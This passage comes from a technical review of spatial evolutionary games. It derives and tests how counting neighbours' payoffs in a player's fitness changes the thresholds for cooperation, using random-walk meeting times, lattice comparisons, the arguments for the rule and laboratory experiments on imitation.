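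With w = 0 on the square lattice, cooperators tolerated the highest cost at about K = 0.37. With w = 2, they had a worst K instead of a best one, as at v = 0.5 in the later study. Wang and Perc also concluded that favouring the fittest neighbours "effectively alters the interaction network".

Their model changed how often players picked each neighbour as a candidate to copy, but no player's payoff depended on anyone new. If both this change and a change in scoring count as an altered interaction network, the phrase means little more than that the noise curve has a different shape.

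Wang and Perc also explain the gain in cooperation without mentioning triangles. When players favour successful neighbours, defectors spread faster at first, and soon few cooperators are left to exploit. The remaining clusters of cooperators then recover. A player inside such a cluster nearly always copies another cooperator, because cooperators there earn more than an invading defector. This makes the clusters very robust and could well help them at low noise, where they have the least chance in the plain model.

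The results for the weighted rule have a similar alternative explanation, which is that cooperators get credit for their own gifts. Both this credit and the links to second-order neighbours grow with u, so we cannot tell which of them removes the optimum by raising u. The credit could matter most for a defector who has just turned cooperator at a straight front, because the links to second-order neighbours cancel out there in the donation game. All of the new cooperator's improvement then comes from other changes, including the credit.

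This makes credit a serious candidate, but one position on the lattice is not enough evidence to settle the question. In the public goods game, the links to second-order neighbours cancel in the same position, yet simulations by Flores and colleagues suggest that these links help cooperators at low noise.

### A simulation that would separate the causes

The experiment needs to switch off each effect while leaving the other in place. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2011) provides a precedent by separating the sources of a player's payoff from the players it can copy. In its public goods games on the square lattice, groups ranged from 5 to 445 players. Players could copy their four nearest neighbours, everyone in the group centred on them, or everyone in any of their groups.

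Cooperators survived with a smaller multiplication factor when players could copy fewer of the people who affected their payoffs. Large groups helped least when players earned payoffs from a single group but could copy members of all their groups. These results suggest that payoffs from players one cannot copy can help cooperation. The weighted rule provides such payoffs through second-order neighbours, but Szolnoki and Perc's design does not isolate credit for a player's own contributions.

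The donation game makes that possible, because the benefits from the player itself and from second-order neighbours are separate terms in the neighbours' average payoff there. A simulation could compare four versions of the score:

- the player's own payoff only, as in the plain model;
- the full weighted rule;
- the weighted rule without the benefits from second-order neighbours, which leaves the credit for one's own gifts;
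- the weighted rule without the benefits from the player itself, which leaves the links to second-order neighbours.

With b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.5, cooperating lowers a player's own fitness by 0.5 under the full rule and the credit-only version, but by 2 under the links-only version. A direct neighbour's cooperation adds 1 to the player's fitness in all three cases.

For each version, the researchers would measure the smallest benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperators survive, on a very large lattice and over a wide range of K. The range would need to include K values well below 0.1, because the versions spread scores out differently and the optimal K may shift. The kagome lattice could serve as a control, since the plain model with the simplified game has no optimal K there.

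If the optimum disappeared with links only and remained with credit only, the two 2011 teams would have been right about the cause. The opposite result would mean that cooperators benefit at low noise mainly because their gifts count towards their own fitness. If the optimum disappeared in both versions, we could not tell the two effects apart from a noise curve. If it disappeared only under the full rule, the effects would have to act together. Running the full rule at u = 0.4 and u = 0.5, with players updating both one at a time and all at once, would also show why the two published curves disagree.

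## Exact thresholds under weak selection

Under weak selection, the effect of crediting players for their own gifts can be separated algebraically from the effect of links to second-order neighbours, without simulation. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* represents a population's history as random walks on its network, which gives the exact benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation when fitness is a player's own payoff. The same method works when fitness includes the neighbours' average payoff.

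### From strategies to random walks

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* uses the donation game with death-birth updating. In each step, a random player copies the strategy of one neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to 1 + δ × the neighbour's fitness, where δ is very small. The updating player's own fitness has no influence, whereas under the Fermi rule a player compares a neighbour's fitness with its own.

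Two neighbours of the same player are two steps apart on the network. Cooperation therefore increases if a cooperator scores higher than the player at the end of a two-step random walk, which moves to a random neighbour and then to a random neighbour of that neighbour. The second step may return to the cooperator.

This comparison has to hold on average over every arrangement of strategies from the first cooperator's appearance until all players have the same strategy. Under weak selection, payoffs barely affect these arrangements, so one can average over neutral evolution, in which players copy their neighbours at random. The only remaining unknown is how often two given players have the same strategy.

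Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this line of descent is a random walk. The lines of two players eventually meet at a common source, and their strategies can differ only if the first cooperator appeared after that source. The expected time during which they differ equals the expected time two random walkers starting from the players' positions take to meet, if one walker, chosen at random, moves at each step.

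Let t(n) be the average meeting time of two walkers who start at the two ends of an n-step random walk, and let L be the expected length of the whole process. A cooperator pays the cost for the full time L, and a random neighbour of it cooperates for a time L − t(1). A player two steps away cooperates for L − t(2), and that player's neighbours, three steps from the first cooperator, for L − t(3). Selection favours cooperation if

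−cL + b[L − t(1)] > −c[L − t(2)] + b[L − t(3)].

L cancels, which leaves

b[t(3) − t(1)] > c·t(2).

### Thresholds when only a player's own payoff counts

The meeting times follow from a short argument. Put two walkers at the ends of an n-step walk and let one of them move. They have used one unit of time and now stand at the ends of a walk with n + 1 steps, so t(n) would equal 1 + t(n + 1). But with some probability p(n), the n-step walk ends where it started, and the walkers have already met. For these pairs, the sum wrongly includes the time that two walkers who leave the same position need to meet again. If every position in the network is alike, this time is N on average, where N is the number of players. Correcting for it gives

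t(n + 1) = t(n) + N·p(n) − 1.

A walk of no steps always ends where it began, so p(0) = 1. A single step never does, so p(1) = 0. With k neighbours each, a two-step walk returns with probability 1/k. The meeting times are therefore

- t(0) = 0
- t(1) = N − 1
- t(2) = N − 2
- t(3) = N + N/k − 3
- t(4) = N + N/k + N·p(3) − 4

When every player has the same number of neighbours, the average time to meet again is N, but players' positions can still differ, and so can their individual times. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) gives the example of the Frucht graph, in which every player has three neighbours but no two positions are equivalent. Differences between positions do not affect the thresholds for own payoff, which depend only on the average time, but they do matter for p(3), because some players can belong to more triangles than others.

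Inserting the meeting times into the death-birth condition gives

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

In a large population the right-hand side approaches k, the number of neighbours, so the benefit must be more than k times the cost. As McAvoy and colleagues recount, Ohtsuki and others derived this rule in 2006 using an approximation, and later work added the corrections for finite populations. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) note in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* that cooperation is never favoured if players have N/2 or more neighbours. In that case the denominator is zero or negative.

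The assumption of weak selection is less restrictive than it sounds. In simulations of networks with 100 players, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* found that the predicted thresholds were accurate even when cooperating lowered a player's reproductive rate by 2.5 per cent.

The weak-selection form of the Fermi rule, called pairwise comparison, pits a player against one neighbour instead of two neighbours against each other. A cooperator must then outscore a player one step away, and the condition becomes

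b[t(2) − t(1)] > c·t(1), or −b > c(N − 1).

No positive benefit and cost can satisfy this condition. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result as a critical ratio of 1 − N. A cooperator's neighbour pays the cost less often than the cooperator does, and it receives slightly more benefit because the cooperator is one of its neighbours.

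Cooperation survives in lattice simulations with the Fermi rule at low noise, but only because cooperators form compact clusters, which weak selection cannot maintain.

### Adding the neighbours' average

In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang and colleagues point out that neutral evolution does not depend on the game, so a new payoff function can simply replace the old one in the condition for cooperation. The weighted rule is one such function. If s(n) is the chance that an n-step walk from a player ends at a cooperator, and s(0) is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, the player's fitness divided by k is

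(1 − u)[−c·s(0) + b·s(1)] + u[−c·s(1) + b·s(2)].

The neighbours' average moves each term one step further out. Under death-birth updating, each s(n) in the score contributes t(n + 2) − t(n) to the condition, which becomes

b{(1 − u)[t(3) − t(1)] + u[t(4) − t(2)]} > c{(1 − u)t(2) + u[t(3) − t(1)]}.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, published an equivalent condition. Their fitness is a player's own payoff plus λ times its neighbours' average, so λ = u/(1 − u) reproduces the weighted rule up to a constant factor. Their main result for a shared λ is a ratio of meeting times. Inserting the times listed above gives a simpler expression when every position is alike:

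b/c > [(1 − u)N + uN/k − 2] / [N/k + uN·p(3) − 2].

For a large population this is

b/c > [k(1 − u) + u] / [1 + uk·p(3)].

Under pairwise comparison, each s(n) contributes t(n + 1) − t(n) instead. The condition is

b(uN/k − 1) > c[(1 − u)N − 1],

and for a large population

b/c > k(1 − u)/u.

These explicit formulas, and the condition for pairwise comparison, do not appear to have been published, but at u = 0 they give the known results for both updating rules. For 50 players with four neighbours each, the death-birth formula at u = 0 gives 48/10.5 = 4.571, the value Xiong and colleagues report for a random regular network of that size.

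| Weight u | Death-birth, square lattice | Death-birth, kagome lattice | Pairwise comparison, either lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | never |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The entries are the values that b/c must exceed in a large population. Under pairwise comparison, no value of b/c is high enough when fitness depends only on own payoff. Even a small weight on the neighbours' average makes the threshold finite, though high. At u = 0.5 it is 4, the same as for death-birth updating with own payoff only.

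Other copying rules fall in between. Wang and colleagues also study a rule in which a player compares itself with all its neighbours and may keep its own strategy. With own payoff only, b/c must exceed k + 2 under this rule, which is 6 on the square lattice. Their general condition is a weighted sum of the two comparisons, with weight 2 for players one step away and weight k for players two steps away. With the weighted score at u = 0.5, the threshold on the square lattice falls to 2.8.

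### Which effective links matter

The formulas have a simple reading in terms of the effective interaction network. In a large population, the meeting times differ appreciably only through the terms N·p(n), which come from walks that return to their start. The condition for pairwise comparison therefore reduces to

ub − (1 − u)ck > 0.

The left-hand side is the weight of a player's link to itself. Selection favours cooperation exactly when cooperating raises a player's own fitness, and links to second-order neighbours have no effect. Under death-birth updating, the weight of a player's link to itself plus the average weight of its link to one direct neighbour must be positive.

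With b = 3, c = 1, k = 4 and u = 0.5, these weights are −0.5 and 1 on the square lattice. Their sum is positive, so selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating, but not under pairwise comparison. At u = 0 the weights are −4 and 3, and selection favours cooperation under neither rule.

So the 2011 explanation, that cooperators gain from new links to second-order neighbours, is wrong at weak selection for pairwise comparison, the weak-selection form of the rule those studies used. Cooperators gain because their own costs count for less and the benefits they give their neighbours count towards their own fitness. This does not settle what happens at low noise, where clusters matter and the noise curves changed shape.

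The order of the two updating rules' thresholds also reverses as u rises. On the square lattice, pairwise comparison has the lower threshold once u exceeds 2/3. Above that value, a direct neighbour's cooperation lowers a player's fitness at the critical ratio, because the player's score includes much of the neighbour's cost. Only the death-birth condition includes this effect.

Some thresholds in the table are below 1, so selection can favour cooperation even when its cost exceeds its benefit. This cannot happen when fitness is a player's own payoff, because *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* proves that any positive threshold is then above 1. Under pairwise comparison, the weighted rule gives a threshold below 1 when u exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 on the square lattice. On that lattice, with b = 1, c = 1.2 and u = 0.9, selection favours cooperation although each player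 gets −0.8 under universal cooperation and 0 under universal defection.

### From the donation game to the simplified lattice game

The 2011 simulations used the temptation T, not b and c. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* converts a donation-game threshold R into a condition for any two-player game. For the simplified lattice game, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators if

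T < (R + 1)/(R − 1).

The conversion also works for the weighted rule, because it requires only that fitness is proportional to the payoffs in the game and that the updating rule treats both strategies alike. Under pairwise comparison on the square lattice, the limit on T is 1.13 at u = 0.2, 1.4 at u = 0.4 and 1.67 at u = 0.5. It reaches 2 at u = 4/7 (about 0.57).

The simulations by Wang, Du and colleagues at T = 1.2 show a similar progression between u = 0.2 and u = 0.6, and their extinction threshold of 1.82 at u = 0.5 is not far above 1.67. These quantities measure different things, and clusters help cooperators at low noise, so exact agreement would be a coincidence. But most of the effect of u appears even when selection is too weak for clusters to matter.

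For Wu and Yang's sharing model, the weak-selection threshold at a sharing fraction of 0.4 is 6, well above the ratio of 3.2 at which cooperators could still survive. When the benefit is twice the cost, the weak-selection threshold for the sharing fraction is 2/3, close to the 0.7 above which cooperators took over.

### Triangles help only when neighbours' payoffs count

A three-step walk returns to its start only by going round a triangle. This makes p(3) a measure of clustering, and if C is the clustering coefficient, the share of a player's pairs of neighbours who are also linked to each other, then

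p(3) = C(k − 1)/k².

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives C as 0 for the square lattice, 1/3 for the kagome lattice and 2/5 for the triangular lattice. Players have four neighbours on both the square and kagome lattices, but p(3) is 0 on the square lattice and 1/16 on the kagome lattice. At u = 0.5, the death-birth threshold is therefore 2.5 on the square lattice and 2.5/1.125 = 2.22 on the kagome lattice. On the triangular lattice, where players have six neighbours, triangles lower the threshold from 3.5 to 3.

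The formula multiplies p(3) by u because triangles affect the threshold only through the neighbours' payoffs, so at u = 0 the clustering coefficient drops out and the square and kagome lattices have the same threshold. If two of a player's neighbours are linked, each one's cooperation raises the other's payoff, and so raises the average that counts towards the player's fitness. Under pairwise comparison, triangles make no difference at any u, because that condition includes only a player's link to itself, which a triangle does not change.

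The arrangement of the triangles is also irrelevant under weak selection, where the threshold depends on how many triangles each player belongs to. In the lattice made of four-player groups, each player belongs to three triangles, so C is 1/2 and the death-birth threshold at u = 0.5 is 2.11, lower than on the kagome lattice. But at low noise, this lattice behaved almost like the square lattice because its triangles do not join up.

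Public goods games on networks follow the same pattern without any weighting, because second-order neighbours contribute directly to a player's payoff. *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) writes this payoff in the same form as the weighted score, as a sum of terms for the player, a random neighbour and a player reached by a two-step walk. On the square lattice with multiplication factor r, a contribution of 1 and payoffs averaged over the five groups, the weights of these terms are r/25 − 1, 8r/25 and 16r/25.

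Wang and colleagues derive the factor that selection needs to favour contributing. For large populations with death-birth updating, it is

r > (k + 1)²/[(k − 1)C + k + 3].

The death-birth threshold is 25/7 (about 3.57) on the square lattice and 25/8 (about 3.13) on the kagome lattice. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is k + 1 = 5 on both lattices, above which contributors get back more than they put in. The link weights give the same thresholds. On the square lattice, contributing changes a player's own total payoff by r − 5, and a neighbour's contribution adds 2r/5 because the two players share two groups. The death-birth condition r − 5 + 2r/5 > 0 gives r > 25/7.

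*Public goods games on any population structure* found this effect on irregular networks too. The researchers started with a ring of 100 players, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and moved links to random players. The factor needed for cooperation rose as the triangles disappeared. They found that clustering helped notably only under death-birth updating, where players two steps apart compete. They attribute the benefit to that competition combined with payoffs from second-order neighbours. The weighted rule also combines the two, but in a game between pairs.

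### Networks with unequal positions

No short formula exists when positions differ, so a computer has to find the meeting time of every pair. Wang and colleagues wrote that a laptop runs out of memory at about a thousand players. McAvoy describes an algorithm that handled 4,000 players in about 26 minutes on a laptop, and its results can be reused for any game on the same network.

Xiong and colleagues calculated that thresholds on scale-free and regular networks differ even at λ = 0. With 50 players and an average of about four links each, the threshold is 5.12 on the scale-free network and 4.57 on the regular one. Thresholds on regular, small-world and scale-free networks all fell at λ = 0.5, equivalent to u = 1/3, and rose at λ = −0.5, where players do better if their neighbours do worse. Payoffs in this model are averages per game, so a hub does not pass a large accumulated payoff on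 to its neighbours as it would under the weighted rule with P̄.

They also let only one player take its neighbours' payoffs into account. On a scale-free network, the effect on the threshold grew roughly in proportion to that player's number of links, so a hub that did so helped cooperation far more than a player with few links. When players had different values of λ, the average was not enough to predict the threshold. On regular and small-world networks, a wider spread of λ around an average near zero made cooperation harder, while on scale-free networks the effect depended on the shape of the distribution.

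An optimisation program searched for the individual values that made cooperation easiest, and lowered the threshold in a high-school friendship network from 7.43 to 0.09. The best sets combined strongly positive values with some negative ones. With a threshold this low, selection can again favour gifts that cost the giver more than they benefit the recipient. Xiong and colleagues also warn that a lower threshold need not mean higher welfare, but their reason is that the model leaves out the effort of monitoring and comparing.

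### Does the rule need a network?

Much of the effect survives without one. Suppose players from a very large population meet in random groups of G and play the public goods game. Wang and Szolnoki (2024), in *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, work out payoffs for this case in an appendix, where a player's score gives a weight u to the average payoff of its co-players. A contribution of 1 returns r/G to every member. It changes the contributor's own payoff by r/G − 1 and the co-players' average by r/G, and so the contributor's score by

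(1 − u)(r/G − 1) + u·r/G = r/G − (1 − u).

If everyone uses this score, cooperators outscore defectors when

r > (1 − u)G.

For groups of five, the required factor falls from 5 at u = 0 to 2.5 at u = 0.5, and above u = 0.8 any factor greater than 1 is enough. The threshold does not depend on noise, because every cooperator has the same advantage over every defector, whatever the share of cooperators. (Wang and Szolnoki's own model, where self-regarding and other-regarding players compete, has a different boundary.)

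The same reasoning applies to the donation game between random pairs. Cooperating lowers the player's fitness by (1 − u)c through its own payoff and raises it by ub through its partner's payoff, so cooperation spreads when b/c exceeds (1 − u)/u. This is the pairwise-comparison threshold with k = 1. On a network, a cooperator with k neighbours bears the cost c k times but raises its neighbours' average payoff by only b, so the threshold gains a factor of k.

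The outcome is very different if everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. Each player then has N − 1 neighbours, and a three-step walk returns with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1)². With these values, the finite-population conditions for death-birth updating and pairwise comparison both reduce to

u > (N − 1)/N,

whatever b and c are. This is the threshold that follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector directly, which is another check on the formulas.

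Neither population has any spatial structure, so the difference must come from whose payoffs count towards a player's score. In random groups, the score includes the payoffs of the few players who just gained from its contribution, and the defectors it competes with were mostly in other groups. On the complete network, a cooperator's gifts raise the payoffs of all the others, and these payoffs also enter its rivals' scores, so defectors get nearly as much credit for the gifts as the cooperator does.

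On the star, a small neighbourhood is not sufficient either. Under death-birth updating, only the hub can replace a leaf, and the leaves compete to replace the hub. The hub is every leaf's only neighbour, so all leaves have the same neighbourhood average payoff. A cooperating leaf raises that average for its rivals as much as for itself, so its score is (1 − u)c lower than a defecting leaf's. Cooperation on the star therefore fails at every benefit-to-cost ratio for any u below 1.

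## Reasons for counting neighbours' payoffs, and whether people do so

Because the weight u strongly affects cooperation, a modeller needs a good reason to set it above zero. Researchers have argued that a player's surroundings affect its success, that players care about one another, that they share what they earn, and that neighbours are relatives.

How well each argument works depends on what the score f represents, because modellers use the word fitness for several different quantities. In biology, fitness is reproductive success, roughly the number of surviving offspring. Economists work with utility, which measures what a person values and guides choices whether or not it leads to offspring. If copying represents people imitating one another, f could be what an imitator sees of someone else's success.

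### Surroundings as well as inheritance

Wang, Du and colleagues support the rule with two examples. People in elite teams learn skills from excellent teammates, and animals in strong groups find it easier to catch prey and resist predators. Wang, Murks and colleagues take a player's own payoff as the best reflection of the strategy it inherited, and its neighbours' average payoff as the simplest measure of its environment. Their example is a young lion, which suckles by instinct but must learn to hunt and to defend its territory, and is unlikely to survive if it fails at either.

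But a player's own payoff already depends on its environment. On the square lattice at T = 1.2, a defector earns 4.8 among cooperators and nothing among defectors, with the same inherited strategy. The neighbours' average also counts how well the neighbours are doing, and they may be doing well at the player's expense. The weighted rule even raises a lone cooperator's score because the defectors around it earn well by exploiting it. In the examples of the team and the hunting group, by contrast, successful neighbours help the individual.

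The lion example may even support a negative weight, since strong neighbours make a territory harder to defend.

If f is reproductive success, the neighbours' success must somehow affect the player's reproduction. Animals might share meat, which is a transfer of payoff. Teammates might teach a newcomer, which would raise the newcomer's own payoff in later rounds. Protection from predators fits the average best, because a strong group can protect one more member without protecting the others less. Neither 2011 study models any of these mechanisms, so the argument makes a positive u plausible for some groups but gives no reason to expect it in general.

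### Players who care about others

Szabó and Szolnoki treat the score as a utility that gives weight Q to the partners' income and 1 − Q to the player's own. Players with Q = 0 are selfish, those with Q = 1/2 are "fraternal", and those with Q = 1 care only about their partners, as lovers might. Players choose a strategy by applying the Fermi formula to their own utility under each one, rather than by copying neighbours.

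Szabó and Szolnoki simulated lattices at least 400 players wide with K = 0.25. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gave 0. They varied T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and S, the payoff for being exploited. In the limit of low noise, selfish players all defected for every T and S that made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The range of payoffs that led to universal defection was smaller at Q = 1/3 and disappeared at Q = 1/2, where the population always settled into the arrangement with the highest total payoff. Everyone cooperated if T + S was below 2, and otherwise cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern.

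In the simplified lattice game, where S = 0, a player with four cooperating neighbours has a utility of 4 if it cooperates and 4(1 − Q)T if it defects. At low noise, everyone therefore cooperates up to T = 1/(1 − Q), which is 1.25 at Q = 0.2 and 2 at Q = 0.5.

More concern for others is not always better. At Q = 1 the payoffs T and S swap roles, and in some games the players all defect again. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the "lovers' dilemma" and illustrate it with an O. Henry short story in which a husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife, who has sold her hair to buy a fob for his watch.

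Caring about others is a good reason to include their payoffs in utility, but it doesn't fit well with copying. A person who cares about their neighbours would consider how their choice affects those neighbours. Under the weighted rule, a player instead copies someone with a higher score, which depends partly on the payoffs of that other player's neighbours.

In the donation game on the square lattice with b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.6, a lone cooperator scores 0.2 and each defector beside it scores 0.6, so at K = 0.1 the cooperator copies a defector with a probability of 98 per cent. Once it does, everyone defects and scores 0, so the switch has lowered the player's own score. Under Szabó and Szolnoki's rule, the same player would prefer to cooperate whenever Q is above c/(b + c), here 0.25, regardless of its neighbours' payoffs.

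### Players who share what they earn

Players in Wu and Yang's model share a fraction α of their payoff, and the model does not rely on preferences. Wu and Yang contrast a player's actual payoff after sharing with the "virtual payoff" that players maximise in models like Szabó and Szolnoki's. They call α the degree of relatedness between neighbours, but use the term broadly, for a common destiny that can come from living close together as well as from shared genes. They also compare the players to a firm's stakeholders, who, according to one economic theory, do better when they trust one another.

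Sharing partly compensates the victims of a defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone defector among cooperators earns 12 and each of its neighbours earns 5. If everyone shares half their payoff, the defector gives 1.5 to each neighbour. After sharing, the defector has 8.5 and its neighbours have 7 each, so its lead shrinks from 7 to 1.5.

At α = 0.2, cooperators in the simulations survived until the benefit fell to about 6 times the cost, compared with 11 times without sharing. Wu and Yang also compared clusters at settings that all gave about 56 per cent cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, clusters of cooperators were much larger when players shared half their payoff than when they shared nothing. The difference was smaller in the snowdrift game. The gain in cooperation did not depend on whether players updated all at once or one at a time, and it also appeared with the Fermi rule and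 on a random regular network.

Of the four reasons, this one most plausibly concerns fitness in the biological sense, because shared food or money can support offspring. But it does not explain why players share. Suppose everyone cooperates, earns 8 and shares half. A player who stops sharing keeps its 8 and still receives 4 from its neighbours, so it has 12 while they have only 7 each. Players who copy the more successful would therefore soon stop sharing if they could.

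In Wu and Yang's model they have no such choice. The paper suggests imagining a "super-organizer" who collects a fraction of everyone's payoff and distributes it among the neighbours. This is in effect a tax. Cooperation does well under it in the model, but the model doesn't explain who imposes it.

### Relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if the helper and the recipient are close enough relatives. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is rb > c, where b is the fitness the recipient gains, c is the fitness the helper loses, and r is relatedness, roughly the probability that the two have inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. Szabó and Szolnoki trace the idea of weighting a partner's payoff to work on games between relatives by Alan Grafen in 1979 and John Maynard Smith in 1982.

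If each neighbour's payoff counts in proportion to r, a player's score is P + rkP̄. This gives the same ranking of players as the weighted rule with

u = rk/(1 + rk).

With four neighbours and r = 1/3, u is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Biologists have two ways of counting the effects of help. Neighbour-modulated fitness is the number of offspring an individual has, including any that result from others' help. Inclusive fitness is the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring plus its effects on the offspring of others, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to them. It leaves out the effects of help the individual receives. When applied correctly, the two methods usually give the same answer about whether a behaviour will spread.

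The weighted rule counts the help a player gives, as inclusive fitness does, but also the help the player receives. A benefit can therefore count twice, once in the giver's fitness and once in the recipient's.

Whether this matters depends on the copying rule. Under pairwise comparison on the square lattice, in a large population with weak selection, cooperation is favoured when b/c > k(1 − u)/u. Setting u = rk/(1 + rk) gives b/c > 1/r, which is Hamilton's rule. Relatedness counts only once because the lattice alone gives cooperators no advantage under this copying rule.

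Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak calculated that, under death-birth updating on a network with four neighbours each, two neighbours have the same strategy by descent with a probability of 1/3. The threshold of 4 for own payoff already includes this effect. Adding the neighbours' payoffs with r = 1/3 counts the same relatedness twice and lowers the threshold to 16/7, or about 2.3.

A defender of the rule could reply that genetic relatedness may be separate from the relatedness that copying creates. If the players are family members who copy one another's habits, their genetic relatedness does not come from copying, so relatedness is not counted twice. But then copying is no longer reproduction, and genetic relatedness would have to affect what the players want or what they share.

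In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) treat concern for relatives as a result of selection on personal fitness, not as part of that fitness. Their population lives in many small groups, and some offspring move to other groups. They define personal fitness as an individual's expected number of surviving descendants after one time period, including itself if it survives. When selection on this quantity is weak, individuals end up behaving as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs.

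The weighted sum also differs from the weighted rule in that it combines an individual's own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone behaved in the same way, and the difference between the individual's payoff and those of its neighbours. The sum includes this last term because neighbours compete for the same places in the group, so a neighbour's success can also be a disadvantage. Lehmann and colleagues found no simple goal of this kind under stronger selection, such as that in the simulations with K = 0.1.

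Kinship also limits how large the weight can be. If one adult per group dies in each period, relatedness in their model is

(1 − m)/(1 − m + Nm),

where m is the probability that an offspring moves away and N is here the number of adults in the group. For groups of five, relatedness is 0.64 if a tenth of the offspring leave and 0.17 if half do. The weight therefore follows from migration and group size, and a modeller who appeals to kinship cannot choose it freely.

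### What an imitator can see

Imitators' limited information could also justify a mixed score. An observer may be unable to separate a neighbour's earnings from those of the people around that neighbour, so the observer's estimate would be a mixture of P and P̄.

However, players would presumably still know their own earnings, so only the neighbour's score would be a mixture. At T = 1.2 and u = 0.6, a lone cooperator earns 0 and sees a score of 0.48 in each neighbouring defector, while each of those defectors earns 1.2 and sees 0.72 in the cooperator. The cooperator is behind in both comparisons, as it is at any u below 1. Under the weighted rule, which mixes both scores, the cooperator is ahead as soon as u exceeds one half. Poor information about others therefore cannot justify the rule in its present form.

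Information about neighbours' scores can affect cooperation even when each player's score depends only on its own payoff, as in the model of Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Players in this model differ in how many neighbours' scores they can see and how much weight they give to their own score. In the donation game, selection favours cooperation most when players ignore their own score and choose among at least two neighbours. Seeing more than two makes no further difference.

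### Does the rule assume altruism?

The most obvious objection is that the weighted rule builds in the altruism it is supposed to explain. With b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours, cooperating raises a player's own score when u is above 4/7. The player then no longer faces a dilemma in terms of score, so it is not surprising that cooperators do well.

But cooperation also gains at smaller weights, where the dilemma remains. In simulations by Wang, Du and colleagues with T = 1.2, some cooperators survived at u = 0.2. At this weight, cooperating lowers the score of any player with at least two cooperating neighbours, by 0.1 if there are two and 0.44 if there are four. So the result is only partly built into the rule.

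The 2011 studies can also be read as claims about what happens if neighbours' payoffs matter. This is a legitimate question, but explaining real cooperation also requires a reason why u is above zero. Researchers would have to show that concern for neighbours can evolve by itself, or find it in real populations.

No study has taken u from data. Each tries a range of values, and the results vary widely across that range. In a large population under weak selection, the threshold for pairwise comparison on the square lattice is 36 at u = 0.1 and 4 at u = 0.5, so some value of u would fit almost any level of cooperation.

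Wu and Yang cite a large body of experimental evidence that people care about each other, and Szabó and Szolnoki cite research on charity and aversion to inequality. These findings make it likely that others' payoffs matter to people's utility, but they are weak evidence of how much weight people give to their neighbours' average total earnings, and even weaker evidence that people copy those who score well on a mixture of own payoff and neighbours' average payoff.

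### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

Both the weighted rule and the standard model assume that players copy more successful neighbours. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption in the laboratory in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, with 400 students in 25 groups of 16. Each group formed a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. Students played 25 rounds with their four neighbours, choosing one action each round towards all four, and then saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer rearranged the players after every round.

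Each player got €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection, while a defector who met a cooperator got €0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. In units of €0.10, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the example used above, with 1 added to each player's payoff per game.

At first, 62 per cent of decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours matched the choice of the most successful player in the neighbourhood, and this share rose over time. People were also more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other strategy had a larger payoff lead over them, as under the Fermi rule. But many switches did not copy a neighbour. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time.

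Cooperation began at about 70 per cent in both treatments and then declined. Having fixed neighbours made no significant difference, and stable clusters of cooperators did not form. Traulsen and colleagues suggest that the frequent spontaneous switches weakened the influence of the lattice.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that much of what looked like copying was not. Defectors were nearly always the highest earners in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be copying the highest earner. To measure this effect, they kept each player's choices but assigned random neighbours, 10,000 times over. Players matched the highest earner only slightly more often among their real neighbours than among random ones, although the difference was statistically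 significant.

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, compared the fixed-neighbour groups with two larger experiments in Spain. The experiments are named after the cities where the organisers worked or held them.

| Experiment | People | Lattice | Neighbours each | Rounds | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Payoff for exploiting a cooperator | Payoff for mutual defection |
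|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 240 | 15 of 4 × 4 | 4 | 25 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Madrid | 169 | 13 × 13 | 8 | 47 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Zaragoza | 625 | 25 × 25 | 4 | 52 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

In all three experiments, an exploited cooperator got nothing. Cooperation started between 55 and 70 per cent and fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Players matched the highest earner in 63 to 76 per cent of decisions, but random rearrangements gave similar results. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant evidence for copying the best or for pairwise comparison, though they could not definitely rule out copying the best.

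### Moody conditional cooperation

The results of all three experiments fit a different rule, called moody conditional cooperation, which depends on players' actions and not on their payoffs. People who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely still if more of their neighbours cooperated.

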